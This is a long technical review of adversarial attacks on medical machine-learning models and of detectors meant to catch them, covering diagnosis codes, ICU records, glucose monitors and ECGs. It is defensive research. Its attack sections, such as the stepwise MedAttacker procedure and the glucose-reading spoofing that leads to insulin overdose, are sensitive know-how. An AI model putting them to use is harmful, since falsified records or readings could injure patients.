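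Now suppose the record also holds a potassium reading from a bedside blood gas analyzer, which agrees closely with the laboratory reading (ρ = 0.95). The bedside reading was also 5.4, and the attacker has not changed it. The distance rises from 4.1 to 41.0, so the detector easily flags the record.

| Score | Only creatinine to compare with | Blood gas potassium also in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Range check on potassium | No reaction | No reaction |
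| Mahalanobis distance on the raw fields | Falls | Rises sharply |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | Rises slightly | Rises sharply, if the autoencoder has learned that the two readings agree |
| Distance on the clinical model's features | Probably little reaction | Reacts only if the features reflect the disagreement |
| Softmax confidence | Reacts only if the model ends up unsure | Reacts only if the model ends up unsure |

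A disagreement between the two readings may well have no effect on the clinical model's output. When two readings nearly always match, the second adds little to a prediction, so training does little to make the network compare them.

### Attacks on diagnosis codes

Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MedAttacker*, attacked models that predict disease from insurance claims. Each patient had about 40 visits, with four or five diagnosis codes per visit. The attack is black-box and needs only the model's risk score:

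1. Measure how much each visit contributes, by running the model on the patient's history with and without it.
2. Remove each code in turn and record how much the risk score changes.
3. Choose a code to replace, partly at random but favoring the visits and codes that matter most. Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) shifts the odds toward choices that work.
4. Try up to ten substitutes from the same diagnostic category and keep the one that moves the score most.
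5. Repeat until the prediction changes or the attack reaches its limit.

For one patient, three substitutions lowered the predicted risk of heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33, which reversed the prediction. The attack replaced alcohol abuse with alcohol dependence, lower back pain with a neck disorder, and chronic airway obstruction with chronic bronchitis. All three new codes are plausible, but the patient's next two visits still listed alcohol abuse, so comparing visits might have raised suspicion. The mismatch would be weak evidence of tampering, since different doctors often code the same condition differently.

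The table shows how often the attack succeeded when it could change five codes in up to 20 visits:

| Model attacked | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiTANet, which uses the time between visits | 23.1% | 21.9% | 26.8% |
| RETAIN, a recurrent network | 9.0% | 8.8% | 14.7% |
| SAnD, a transformer | 3.5% | 12.9% | 4.4% |

Random substitutions succeeded about 1% of the time on average. These rates somewhat understate the danger because Ye and colleagues divided by all test patients, including those whose outcome the model already got wrong. With 15 changes instead of five, the attack's success rate against HiTANet on heart failure rose to 30.5%. Ye and colleagues recommend transformers as a defense, but their results support this only in part, since SAnD was easier to fool than RETAIN on kidney disease.

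Knowing the model's parameters gave the attacker little advantage. *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) describes LAVA, a white-box attack that changes as few entries as possible. When Ye and colleagues ran it against RETAIN, it succeeded on 10.9% to 12.3% of patients.

Attackers with fewer restrictions succeed much more often. In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) attacked four models that predict death in intensive care. The attacker could change 45 of the 74 fields. Two attacks with unlimited queries to the model succeeded on 98% to 100% of the records it had classified correctly. Transfer attacks, limited to a single query, succeeded on 8% to 49%.

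### Looking for abnormal explanations

An attack on a record may leave every field plausible but change which fields most affect the prediction. In *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), Watson and Al Moubayed tried to detect this change with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each field contributes to a prediction.

To see how the division works with two fields, suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death given no information about a patient, 30% given only the potassium, 15% given only the age, and 45% given both. Potassium adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after age, so its SHAP value is the average, 25. Age adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes after potassium, so its value is 10. The two values add up to the full rise from 10% to 45%. With many fields, software has to approximate this average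 over all possible orders.

Watson and Al Moubayed tested two RETAIN models on patient records. One predicts death in intensive care from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. The other predicts high blood pressure from the Henan-Renmin dataset, which has 62 fields for each of 110,300 patients. The LAVA attack reduced accuracy from 81% to 43% on MIMIC-III and from 73% to 44% on Henan-Renmin. For comparison, they trained a network to recognize an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and attacked it with PGD and CW.

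They built two kinds of detector for both types of data. One is a small neural network that learns from the SHAP values of legitimate and attacked inputs. The other is an autoencoder that learns to reproduce the SHAP values of legitimate inputs only. The table gives the share of inputs that each detector classified correctly, with kernel density on the model's features as a baseline:

| Detector | MIMIC-III records | Henan-Renmin records | X-rays, PGD | X-rays, fitted on CW and tested on PGD |
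|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on SHAP values | 77% | 81% | 99% | 46% |
| Autoencoder on SHAP values | 65% | 53% | 79% | 79% |
| Variational autoencoder on SHAP values | 66% | 53% | 88% | 88% |
| Kernel density | 67% | 67% | 83% | 66% |

On X-rays, the autoencoders were as accurate on an unfamiliar attack as on a familiar one, while the trained network fell to about the level of guessing. This result is the basis for calling the method "attack-agnostic". But on records, the autoencoders did no better than kernel density, and on the Henan-Renmin data they were barely better than guessing. The only detector that clearly worked on records was the one trained on LAVA examples, and Watson and Al Moubayed didn't test it on any other record attack.

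Even the autoencoder versions need some attack examples, because they use a support vector machine trained on the reconstruction errors of both normal and attacked inputs. Watson and Al Moubayed suggest that LAVA is harder to detect because it changes the SHAP values less than the image attacks do. Some of the missed inputs may also have been harmless, since the patient-record models were still correct on more than 40% of the altered records.

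### A recurrent autoencoder for hourly records

In *RADAR*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020) designed a detector for records that follow a patient over time. They used 33,521 samples from MIMIC-III, 3,177 of them from patients who died. Each sample had 19 vital signs and lab values at each of 48 time points. They filled gaps with averages, replaced outliers and scaled each measurement from 0 to 1. The clinical model, a recurrent network that processes the time points in order, predicted death with an AUROC of 0.812.

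RADAR's autoencoder is also recurrent. It processes the record forward and backward, compresses it, and rebuilds it one time point at a time, using an attention mechanism to give some time points more weight than others. It learns only from legitimate records. The detector then computes three scores and flags the record if any of them exceeds its threshold. Two of the scores, the reconstruction error and the change in the clinical model's prediction, come from the image detector MagNet. Wang and colleagues added the third, which uses entropy to measure the uncertainty of the clinical model's prediction for the rebuilt record.

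With two outcomes, a prediction of 95% to 5% has an entropy of 0.20, and one of 60% to 40% has an entropy of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. This third check contributed by far the most, probably because the autoencoder undoes part of the attack and leaves the rebuilt record near the decision boundary.

RADAR caught more than 90% of attack inputs, and its detection rate rose with the size of the changes an attack made to the input. It will probably catch a smaller share in practice, for two reasons.

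The attacks in the detection tests were larger than necessary. They continued until the change passed a fixed bound between 0.5 and 1.5, while an attack that stopped as soon as the prediction changed needed a total change of only 0.5 to 0.9 on average, spread over 912 values. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the bound applied to the total change or to the largest change to any single value, but either way, an attacker who stopped early would often make smaller changes than the ones they tested.

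The false alarm rate may also be higher than it looks. Wang and colleagues chose thresholds that let 95% of legitimate records pass. If they did this for each check separately, as their description suggests, the combined false alarm rate is between 5% and 15%. Many of the false alarms would probably come from patients whose prognosis is uncertain.

They also proposed a stronger attack, which adds a term meant to make altered records follow the same distribution as legitimate ones. The term is the density of a normal distribution centered on the altered record x′ and evaluated at the original x. Apart from a constant, this is exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2), which depends only on the distance between the two records. The term therefore adds another penalty on large changes but contains no information about other patients' records. The attack did produce smaller changes and lower detection rates, but these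 results don't show how RADAR would perform against an attacker who imitates real patients.

Razmi, Lou and colleagues later found in *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records* that RADAR detected every conventional attack input on a RETAIN model, but far fewer of the inputs that left the prediction unchanged and distorted its explanation.

### Ordinary shifts in intensive-care tables

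Researchers have studied natural shifts in medical tables more than attacks. The research on shifts gives some idea of how different a record must be before a detector flags it.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021), Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues compared six detectors on intensive-care records from Amsterdam. They advise hospitals to test a detector on realistic groups of patients left out of its training data, such as those on a particular drug or with a new disease. Their best detector was a normalizing flow, a network that transforms the data into a normal distribution through reversible steps and so can assign each record a probability density. It detected COVID-19 patients with an AUROC above 90%, while three simpler detectors, including an autoencoder, had AUROCs above 70%. It also detected patients on drugs that support the heart or blood pressure,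 with an AUROC of up to 97% or 98%.

Those patients are seriously ill in ways that affect many measurements. Subtler differences are much harder to detect. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) showed this by testing 24 detection methods on two American intensive-care databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV. The study excluded patients with missing values. The table gives AUROCs for four of the methods. Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence use a ResNet that predicts death.

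| What differs from the training data | Database | Autoencoder | Flow | Mahalanobis | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients come from the other database | eICU | 96.5% | 100.0% | 96.9% | 63.6% |
| Patients come from the other database | MIMIC-IV | 99.8% | 87.4% | 99.7% | 19.5% |
| Another first care unit | MIMIC-IV | 79.4% | 31.8% | 74.0% | 65.0% |
| Another ethnic group | eICU | 55.1% | 61.1% | 58.4% | 51.3% |
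| Younger patients, after training on those over 70 | eICU | 50.0% | 49.7% | 51.6% | 47.1% |
| One value multiplied by 10 | eICU | 80.5% | 70.2% | 74.4% | 49.4% |
| One value multiplied by 1,000 | eICU | 90.0% | 87.7% | 91.3% | 16.8% |

Most of the detectors can detect patients from a different database, but none can detect those from a different age group. The flow, which Zadorozhny and colleagues found very effective in Amsterdam, did worse than guessing on patients from another care unit, so a hospital can't choose a detector from published rankings alone.

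Softmax confidence is a very poor detector of extreme values. In many networks, the logits keep growing as an input moves away from the training data, so multiplying a value by 1,000 makes the model more confident. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that a transformer largely avoided this, though in a toy example it could still be overconfident in some directions.

Of the changes tested here, the multiplied values most resemble tampering, but they are crude. A simple range check would always catch a potassium of 42 mmol/L, which is impossible in a living patient. Yet the best of the 24 methods reached only 84.4% on eICU when one value was multiplied by ten. Some misses may be unavoidable, because a value of zero stays the same when multiplied.

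An attacker who makes five plausible substitutions changes a patient's record far less than a typical 50-year-old's record differs from an 80-year-old's. A detector that can't tell those two age groups apart probably couldn't recognize such an attack from the record alone. RADAR's results are consistent with this, because its most useful check measures how the clinical model responds to a record rather than how unusual the record is.

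### Checking whether the fields agree

Some attacks on records break rules that a hospital can write down and check without a neural network. A program can reject impossible values, compare fixed facts such as date of birth with earlier records, and redo calculations. Itzhakev and colleagues give the example of body mass index, which is calculated from height and weight. A patient who weighs 70 kg and is 1.75 m tall has an index of 22.9, so a recorded index of 31 must be wrong.

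Other fields are related only approximately, so a defender can train a regression model to predict one field from the rest and flag large errors. In the potassium example, a model using the blood gas reading of 5.4 predicts a laboratory value of 5.34, with a typical error of 0.19. The altered value of 4.2 is about six typical errors too low. A model using only creatinine predicts 4.56 with a typical error of 0.57, so 4.2 is within the typical error.

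The defender should run these checks on the full record, before the software prepares it for the clinical model. Itzhakev and colleagues followed a common practice and kept only one field from each group of fields with correlations above 90%. In the potassium example, this would delete one of the two readings, and with it the evidence of tampering. Replacing outliers beforehand, as Wang and colleagues did, can also hide an edit from the detector.

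Attackers can use the same tools. Itzhakev and colleagues trained regression models to update dependent fields during an attack, so that the altered record stayed coherent. The method works less well when several fields depend on one another, because correcting one can require correcting others.

They also suggest comparing a record only with legitimate records from the class that the model predicts. If an attacker slightly alters a dying patient's record so that the model predicts survival, the record may look normal among all patients but strange among those who survived. Zadorozhny and colleagues had rejected separate models for each class because the software would have to predict the class before checking whether the record was suitable for prediction. This objection is sound for natural shifts but matters less for attacks, because the defender wants to know whether the record fits the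 prediction. In practice, however, the rarer class may have too few patients to define what is normal.

Coherence checks will also produce false alarms, since real records contain typing errors, mixed-up units and outdated patient weights. But each alarm identifies the conflicting fields, so a nurse can look them up or repeat the test. With continuous sensor data, such as the glucose readings in *ROAST* (2026), a detector can also check whether each reading follows plausibly from the ones before.

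### Clinical notes

There is even less evidence on detectors for clinical notes. Ye and colleagues adapted several text attacks to diagnosis codes by treating each visit as a sentence and each code as a word. The best attack succeeded on 10.5% to 14.9% of patients on average, nearly as many as MedAttacker, so attacks transfer easily between text and codes. None of these teams tested a detector on clinical notes, so it is unknown whether detectors transfer too.

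Altered notes are likely to be difficult to detect. Deleting "no" from "no signs of sepsis" leaves a phrase that appears in many genuine notes, so a score for unusual wording would probably miss the change. Misspellings are not a reliable sign of an attack either, because hurried doctors often make them. The altered note might still conflict with the rest of the record, for example if the patient has a normal temperature and white cell count and is not on antibiotics. To find that conflict, a hospital would need software that extracts the diagnosis from the note and compares it with the other fields, and an attacker can target that software too if it is a language model.

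## Fitting a detector to monitoring data from patients

A wearable monitor sends a new reading every few minutes, often with no clinician watching, and software may turn those readings into treatment advice. With a blood test, by contrast, a nurse can repeat a suspicious result before anyone acts on it. Much of the research on attacks against wearable monitoring systems concerns continuous glucose monitors, which help people with diabetes decide how much insulin to take.

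### From a glucose reading to an insulin dose

*ROAST* describes a system that works like this:

1. The sensor measures glucose about every five minutes and sends the reading to a phone app over Bluetooth.
2. The app forwards the reading to a server.
3. A detector on the server checks the reading. If it flags the reading, the patient can review it and the sensor may measure again.
4. If the reading passes, a model uses it to predict the patient's future glucose.
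5. The app turns the prediction into a recommended insulin dose, which the patient approves.

The attacker changes the reading between the sensor and the phone. The detector sits directly in front of the prediction model, so it receives the altered reading. The detector would not protect dosing software that runs on the phone and takes readings straight from the sensor.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 100 mg/dL, the app aims for 120, and one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose by 50. The correct advice is to take no insulin. If an attacker changes the reading to 180 and the model predicts that glucose will stay there, the app recommends (180 − 120) / 50 = 1.2 units. That dose would lower the patient's real glucose to about 40, which is dangerously low. A range check would not stop the attack, because many people with diabetes reach 180 after a meal.

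*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) tested such an attack on recorded data from six patients. The attack targeted a published model because the models in commercial apps are secret. The attacker could read the meals and insulin doses stored on the phone but could change only the glucose readings, and did not know the model's parameters. The attack raised readings to at least 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient, or 180 mg/dL after a meal. In some patients, it made the model predict high glucose for up to 100% of normal fasting readings. In others, it succeeded on only 67.4% of normal fasting readings and 44.2% of normal readings after meals.

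As with CT-GAN's fake nodules, the model's output was reasonable for the false input, so a detector has to find evidence of falsification in the readings themselves.

*Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* (Bird, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) showed that the attack also works on real hardware. The team put a commercial sensor in a stream of fluid and adjusted the fluid's glucose every minute to match a simulated patient. A custom phone app then overwrote the sensor's readings with higher ones, and an open-source insulin controller recommended extra insulin that the simulated patient did not need. Sensors of this kind usually shut down when readings change suspiciously fast, but this one kept working. The team tested one simulated adult eating one meal, and repeated the test three times.

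Checking how readings change over time can limit the damage from an attack. *KnowSafe* (2023) tested such a check in simulations of an artificial pancreas, using a model that predicts the patient's current state from earlier readings and insulin doses. Attackers who made large changes had to stop after a few dosing cycles to avoid detection, and those who made small changes for longer did not alter the doses enough to endanger the simulated patients. In real patients whose glucose is harder to predict, an attacker could probably make larger or longer changes without being detected.

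### Patients with different normal ranges

An invented example shows why a detector's training patients matter. Anna's glucose averages 105 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 15, and Ben's averages 170 with a standard deviation of 45. A simple detector flags any reading more than three standard deviations above the average of its training data. An attacker sends a false reading of 200 for each of them:

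| Detector trained on | Flags readings above | False 200 for Anna | False 200 for Ben | Ben's genuine readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patients | 278 | Missed | Missed | 0.8% |
| Anna only | 150 | Caught | Caught | 67% |
| Each patient separately | 150 for Anna, 305 for Ben | Caught | Missed | 0.1% |

A detector trained on both patients learns too broad a range of normal readings, while one trained only on Anna's data learns a range that is too narrow for Ben. A separate detector for each patient solves the problem for Anna but not for Ben, whose readings often reach 200 without any attack. This approach also needs past data from each patient, which a new user doesn't have.

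In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on data from 12 people with type 1 diabetes. It missed far more false readings from a patient whose glucose was often outside the normal range than from one whose glucose was usually normal, because a false high reading looks ordinary in the first patient's history.

### How ROAST chooses its training data

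That paper is the predecessor of *ROAST*, and both come from the same team. Their idea is to train the detector only on patients whose data is hard to attack. *ROAST* then adds attack inputs made from those patients' data, to keep the detector's picture of normal from becoming too narrow. The method has five steps:

1. Attack every patient's data with URET, a black-box tool that looks for changes that alter the model's output while staying within limits the user sets.
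2. Calculate a risk value for every altered reading.
3. Put each patient's risk values in order of time. The resulting curve is the patient's risk profile.
4. Group patients with similar curves, and find out which group the attack fools less often.
5. Train the detector on that group's legitimate data and on attacked versions of it.

For a true glucose reading g(t) and an altered reading g′(t), the risk value is

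R(t) = S · (g′(t) − g(t))²

The squared difference is 400 when a reading is changed from 160 to 180, and 6,400 when it is changed from 100 to 180. The weight S is supposed to reflect how dangerous it is to alter this measurement. The team had no doctors to set the weight, so they took it from a regression model, which gave −10.78 for glucose.

A negative weight makes every risk value negative, which is odd but harmless here because S multiplies every patient's curve by the same number, so it can't change which curves are most alike. The groups also stayed the same when the team varied S by up to 20%, but for the same reason, this is not very reassuring.

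The 2025 version calculated risk from the change in the model's prediction instead of the change in the reading. This seems closer to the real danger, since the dose depends on the prediction. The team set the weights by hand. Turning a prediction of low glucose into one of high glucose had a weight of 64, because it could lead to insulin for someone who already has too little glucose. Turning normal into high had a weight of 32, and turning normal into low had a weight of 2. A prediction that moved from 90 to 210 would score 32 × 120² = 460,800.

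To group the curves, *ROAST* uses dynamic time warping, which measures how far apart two curves are after stretching or compressing them in time. Two patients with similar peaks at different hours then count as similar. Hierarchical clustering starts with every patient alone and repeatedly merges the closest groups. In all three datasets, the team stopped at two groups:

| Data | What the model predicts | What the attacker alters | Less vulnerable patients |
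|---|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM, diabetes | Future glucose | Glucose, to 125–499 mg/dL fasting or 180–499 after meals | 3 of 12 |
| MIMIC, hospital records | Death | Pacemaker rate, to 150–200 beats per minute | 889 of 13,000 |
| PhysioNet CinC, intensive care | Sepsis | Heart rate, to 120–140 beats per minute | 11,299 of 40,336 |

"Less vulnerable" describes a patient's data rather than their health, but with glucose the two are related. Two of the three less vulnerable patients had the highest ratios of normal to abnormal readings in the group. A detector trained on such patients may learn to treat high glucose as anomalous, which would help it catch attacks that always raise glucose. It would also tend to flag genuine high readings from the other nine patients.

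Adding attack inputs to the training data is called outlier exposure. Usually the detector learns that these inputs are abnormal, but *ROAST* adds them without labels so that the detector learns what lies near the edge of normal. As with data poisoning, the detector could learn to accept attacks as normal. Setting the threshold at the median score of the training data partly compensates, because the detector then counts half of that data as abnormal.

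### What happened to recall and precision

The tests covered five detectors. The nearest-neighbor detector compares a reading with the seven most similar training examples, and the one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the training data. MAD-GAN is a generative adversarial network like those in CT-GAN, but it works on sequences of measurements. Deep SVDD trains a network to map legitimate data close to a central point and flags anything mapped far from it. The fifth is a recurrent autoencoder, the type of network that RADAR uses for hospital records.

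The evaluation used four attacks: URET, which is black-box, and FGSM, PGD and CW, which are white-box. All four were standard attacks, so the results apply only to an attacker who does not know about the detector or does not try to avoid it.

*ROAST* raised recall by an average of 16.2% against the black-box attack and 3.93% against the white-box attack, compared with training on everyone's legitimate data. These are relative increases, so a 16% improvement would take a detector from catching 50% of attack inputs to catching 58%.

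The black-box average covers nine combinations of three detectors and three datasets, but the one-class SVM on MIMIC accounts for most of it. Its recall rose by 89.8%, which means recall must have started at 0.53 or lower, since it can't exceed 1. The other eight combinations improved by about 7% on average. The MIMIC result may not mean much for patients either, because 150 to 200 beats per minute is unusually fast for a pacemaker and a simple range check might catch it.

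On the glucose data, the nearest-neighbor detector gained 27.8% in recall but lost some precision, which is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks. The table gives the main results for which both values are available:

| Measure | Trained on everyone | *ROAST* |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on the more vulnerable patients, whom *ROAST* leaves out of training | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Precision, nearest neighbor, glucose data, black-box attack | 0.594 | 0.565 |
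| Precision, nearest neighbor, white-box attack | 0.601 | 0.393 |
| Precision, one-class SVM, white-box attack | 0.537 | 0.539 |

The first row is the most encouraging. These patients are the easiest to attack, yet the detector's recall for them was 0.71, almost the same as the 0.72 for the patients it was trained on. That still means it missed 29% of the attack inputs.

The nearest-neighbor detector lost little precision against the black-box attack but a great deal against the white-box one, where about six in ten alarms were false. *ROAST* attributes the smaller loss to the fact that this detector compares a reading only with its closest neighbors, so removing nine of the 12 patients leaves some legitimate readings without any close ones. The gains also depend on the attack. Against PGD, recall was 0.62, below the baseline of 0.65.

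*ROAST* does not report the false alarm rate, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. A detector trained only on legitimate data, with its threshold at the median score, flags about half of that data. If it flags new legitimate readings at a similar rate, a recall of 0.65 is poor, because flagging half of all readings at random would give 0.5. Such a detector would be unusable with a sensor that takes a reading every five minutes. The comparison may still show that some patients' data is better for training than others', but it would be more convincing at a threshold that kept false alarms to a level patients could tolerate.

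MAD-GAN's results look much better, but without a false alarm rate they don't show whether it can distinguish attack inputs from normal ones. In the 2025 experiments it flagged every attack input (a recall of 1), whether it was trained on all 12 patients or only three, and in *ROAST*'s white-box test its precision was 0.9996. A detector that flagged every input would also have a recall of 1, and its precision would equal the share of attack inputs in the test.

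The 2025 paper gives some evidence that the choice of patients matters, not just the size of the training set. Elnawawy and colleagues also trained detectors on three randomly chosen patients, repeating this ten times. Training on the three less vulnerable patients gave higher recall for both the nearest-neighbor detector and the one-class SVM. Compared with training on all patients, recall increased by 27.5% and 16.8%, respectively. The dataset has only 12 patients, though, so a few unusual people could have a large effect.

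*ROAST* also reports an average reduction of 88.3% in training time, but this leaves out the time needed to choose the patients. On the glucose data, training MAD-GAN took 7 minutes instead of 29. Simulating the attack took about 25 minutes per patient, or five hours for all 12. A hospital would have to repeat the simulations whenever it updated the risk profiles.

Even the improved detectors miss many attacks, so dosing software needs other protection. *GlucOS* (2024), a system for automated insulin delivery, limits how much insulin its dosing algorithm can give. In a simulation with an algorithm designed to give ten times the insulin needed, three virtual patients still stayed in the target glucose range more than 70% of the time on average. The simulation tested a faulty algorithm, not false sensor readings, but a limit that doesn't depend on the sensor should reduce the harm from false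 readings too.

### Heart signals and disagreement between networks

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and neural networks can use it to recognize abnormal rhythms. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) reports that off-the-shelf hardware could make a simple rhythm classifier give a wrong answer. Unlike a single glucose reading, an ECG contains many closely spaced measurements, so an attacker can spread small changes over the whole signal, just as they can over the pixels of an image.

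Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, tried to detect such attacks with an ensemble, a group of networks that classify the same recording. If an attack fools only some of the networks, their disagreement can serve as a warning. But attacks often transfer from one network to another.

Wiedeman and Wang used two methods to make the networks differ:

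- **Decorrelation** adds a penalty during training if a linear formula can predict one network's features from another's. This added about 10 minutes to nearly six hours of training per network.
- **Fourier partitioning** splits each recording by frequency and gives different networks different parts. One network might learn from slow waves and another from fast ones.

The disagreement score is the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. With two networks and two possible diagnoses, if both networks give each diagnosis 50%, both entropies are 0.69 and the score is zero, because their predictions are uncertain but identical. If one network gives the first diagnosis 95% and the other gives it 5%, the average prediction is again 50%, with an entropy of 0.69, but each network's entropy is only 0.20, so the score is 0.49.

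They tested the ensembles on single-channel recordings with four possible labels: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm, or noise. The attacker had full access to all the networks. The table gives each ensemble's accuracy and what they call its uncertainty accuracy, which is the share of recordings on which the ensemble was either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over all possible thresholds for "uncertain".

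| PGD attack strength | Ordinary ensemble | Decorrelation and partitioning | Decorrelation and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.8%, 81.7% | 85.6%, 81.1% | 80.1%, 77.4% |
| 10 | 66.8%, 66.4% | 59.0%, 63.5% | 76.8%, 74.4% |
| 50 | 2.8%, 17.5% | 5.6%, 67.7% | 58.6%, 56.3% |
| 100 | 0.8%, 15.2% | 0.6%, 68.0% | 23.7%, 32.9% |

Decorrelation and partitioning help the ensemble detect strong attacks but not resist them. At an attack strength of 50, this ensemble gets almost every diagnosis wrong, but it is usually uncertain about its mistakes. The ordinary ensemble makes nearly as many mistakes, but with confidence. Adversarial training preserves more correct diagnoses but gives less warning of the wrong ones. Against the weakest attack, decorrelation and partitioning do slightly worse than the ordinary ensemble on both measures.

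PGD leaves square-edged artifacts that a heart would not produce, so Wiedeman and Wang also tested an attack that smooths its changes to look more natural. The results were similar to those with PGD. At an attack strength of 50, uncertainty accuracy was 66.4% with decorrelation and partitioning and 18.6% with the ordinary ensemble.

On 12-channel recordings with nine possible labels, uncertainty accuracy under a moderate-strength PGD attack rose from 32.8% to 61.8%, but on unattacked recordings it fell from 77.9% to 71.5%. Both ensembles had 80.3% accuracy on the unattacked recordings, so the decline came from less accurate sorting of predictions into certain and uncertain.

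Disagreement within the ensemble is also a poor sign of ordinary errors. On unattacked single-channel recordings, the ensemble with decorrelation and partitioning was uncertain about only 20% of its mistakes, compared with 68% under a PGD attack of strength 50. Both figures are averages over all thresholds, so a hospital's detection rate would depend on the threshold it chose.

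## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

A hospital has to choose one threshold for its detector. Nobody knows in advance what an attack will look like, but every hospital has plenty of data from ordinary patients. Defenders therefore usually decide how many false alarms they can tolerate, use that data to set the threshold, and accept the resulting detection rate.

### From clean data to a threshold

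A defender can set the threshold like this:

1. Set aside legitimate inputs from the hospital that will use the detector. They should come from patients whose data played no part in training the clinical model or fitting the detector.
2. Compute a detection score for each input.
3. Choose a false alarm rate and put the threshold at the matching percentile. For a rate of 3% and 1,000 inputs, sort the scores and use the 970th, so that 30 inputs score higher.
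4. Count how many inputs the threshold flags for each scanner, site and patient group.
5. Repeat all of this whenever the scanners, the clinical model, the software that prepares the images or the mix of patients changes.

*KAISEN* (2026), on auditing models that predict clinical risk, gives similar advice for monitoring them over time. It recommends no default threshold. A hospital has to set a target false alarm rate in advance, calibrate on data from its own patients, and recalibrate when its patient population changes.

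A threshold set by a rule of thumb instead of held-out data can flag many more legitimate images than expected. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) used a rule from factory quality control, flagging any image whose score was more than three standard deviations from the average of the training data. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this rule should flag about 0.3% of legitimate images. In four tests on CT scans and chest X-rays, it flagged between 0.9% and 17.4%.

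The false alarm rate is usually closer to the target when the threshold is set on more held-out inputs. With 1,000 inputs and a target of 3%, the true rate will probably be between 2% and 4%. With 100 inputs, it could be from 1% to 8%. Images of the same patient tend to get similar scores, so 1,000 images from 200 patients give less certainty than 1,000 images from 1,000 patients.

### Ten attacked scans in 100,000

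Suppose a hospital processes 100,000 scans a year and an attacker alters 10 of them. The hospital's detector catches 95% of attack inputs and flags 3% of legitimate ones, roughly the rates that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska reported for their noise test. It will catch 9 or 10 of the altered scans and flag 3% of the other 99,990. That is about 3,000 false alarms a year, or eight a day, and only one flag in 317 will be an attack.

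In general, if a is the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are attacks = aD / (aD + (1 − a)F)

Because a is tiny, the result depends mostly on F. The table keeps the detection rate at 95% and changes only the false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | False alarms per year | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
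| 3% | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 49% |

The lower rows are optimistic, because a threshold that produces so few false alarms would also miss more attacks. Such low rates are also hard to verify. To be reasonably sure that the false alarm rate is below 0.01%, a hospital would have to run about 30,000 clean scans through the detector without a false alarm. Many published tests are far too small for this. The skin test set of Ma and colleagues had 107 images, too few to distinguish a false alarm rate of zero from one of 2%.

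Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse. A glucose sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so a false alarm rate of 1% means about three false alarms per patient per day. Reducing that to one a week would require a rate of about 0.05%.

A defender might raise an alarm only after two flagged readings in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce their rate from 1% to 0.01%. But readings taken five minutes apart are usually similar, so an unusual meal could cause several flags in a row, and the improvement would be much smaller.

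### Why AUROC is not enough

AUROC doesn't depend on how rare attacks are, and it gives equal weight to every false alarm rate from 0% to 100%. A hospital would never use most of these. Consider two invented detectors:

- Detector A scores 80% of attack inputs above every legitimate input. It can't tell the other 20% from legitimate inputs at all.
- Detector B scores every attack input above the most ordinary 80% of legitimate inputs, but can't tell attack inputs from the remaining 20%.

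Detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 90%, but at a false alarm rate of 3%, A catches 81% of attack inputs and B catches 15%.

Something similar happens with real detectors. In *DIsoN*, Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on medical images. In one test, the detector had to flag skin photographs that contained a ruler. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 72.7% and CIDER, which trains the classifier to keep each class in a tight cluster, reached 83.4%, but both had an FPR95 of 60.6%.

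As in other papers, readers have to infer what FPR95 counts here. The skin results match whole numbers of images out of 142, which is about the number of normal photographs in the test, whereas 251 photographs had rulers. So FPR95 must be the share of normal photographs flagged when a detector catches 95% of those with rulers. For both detectors, that share is six in ten.

Someone who is judging a detector should therefore ask for:

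- the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate the hospital could live with, such as 1% or 0.1%, separately for each kind of attack
- the number of legitimate inputs and patients used to measure that false alarm rate
- the expected number of false alarms per day at the hospital's own volume
- the false alarm rate for the worst-affected scanner, site and patient group

### Detectors on ordinary clinical data

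Tests of attack detection usually take their legitimate inputs from the same collection as the training data, but a clinic also receives images from other machines, images of unusual patients, and images sent by mistake. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) sorts such inputs into unrelated images, badly prepared images, and correctly prepared images of something missing from the training data, such as a new disease. Many detectors could identify the first two kinds, but none did significantly better than guessing on chest X-rays showing unfamiliar diseases.

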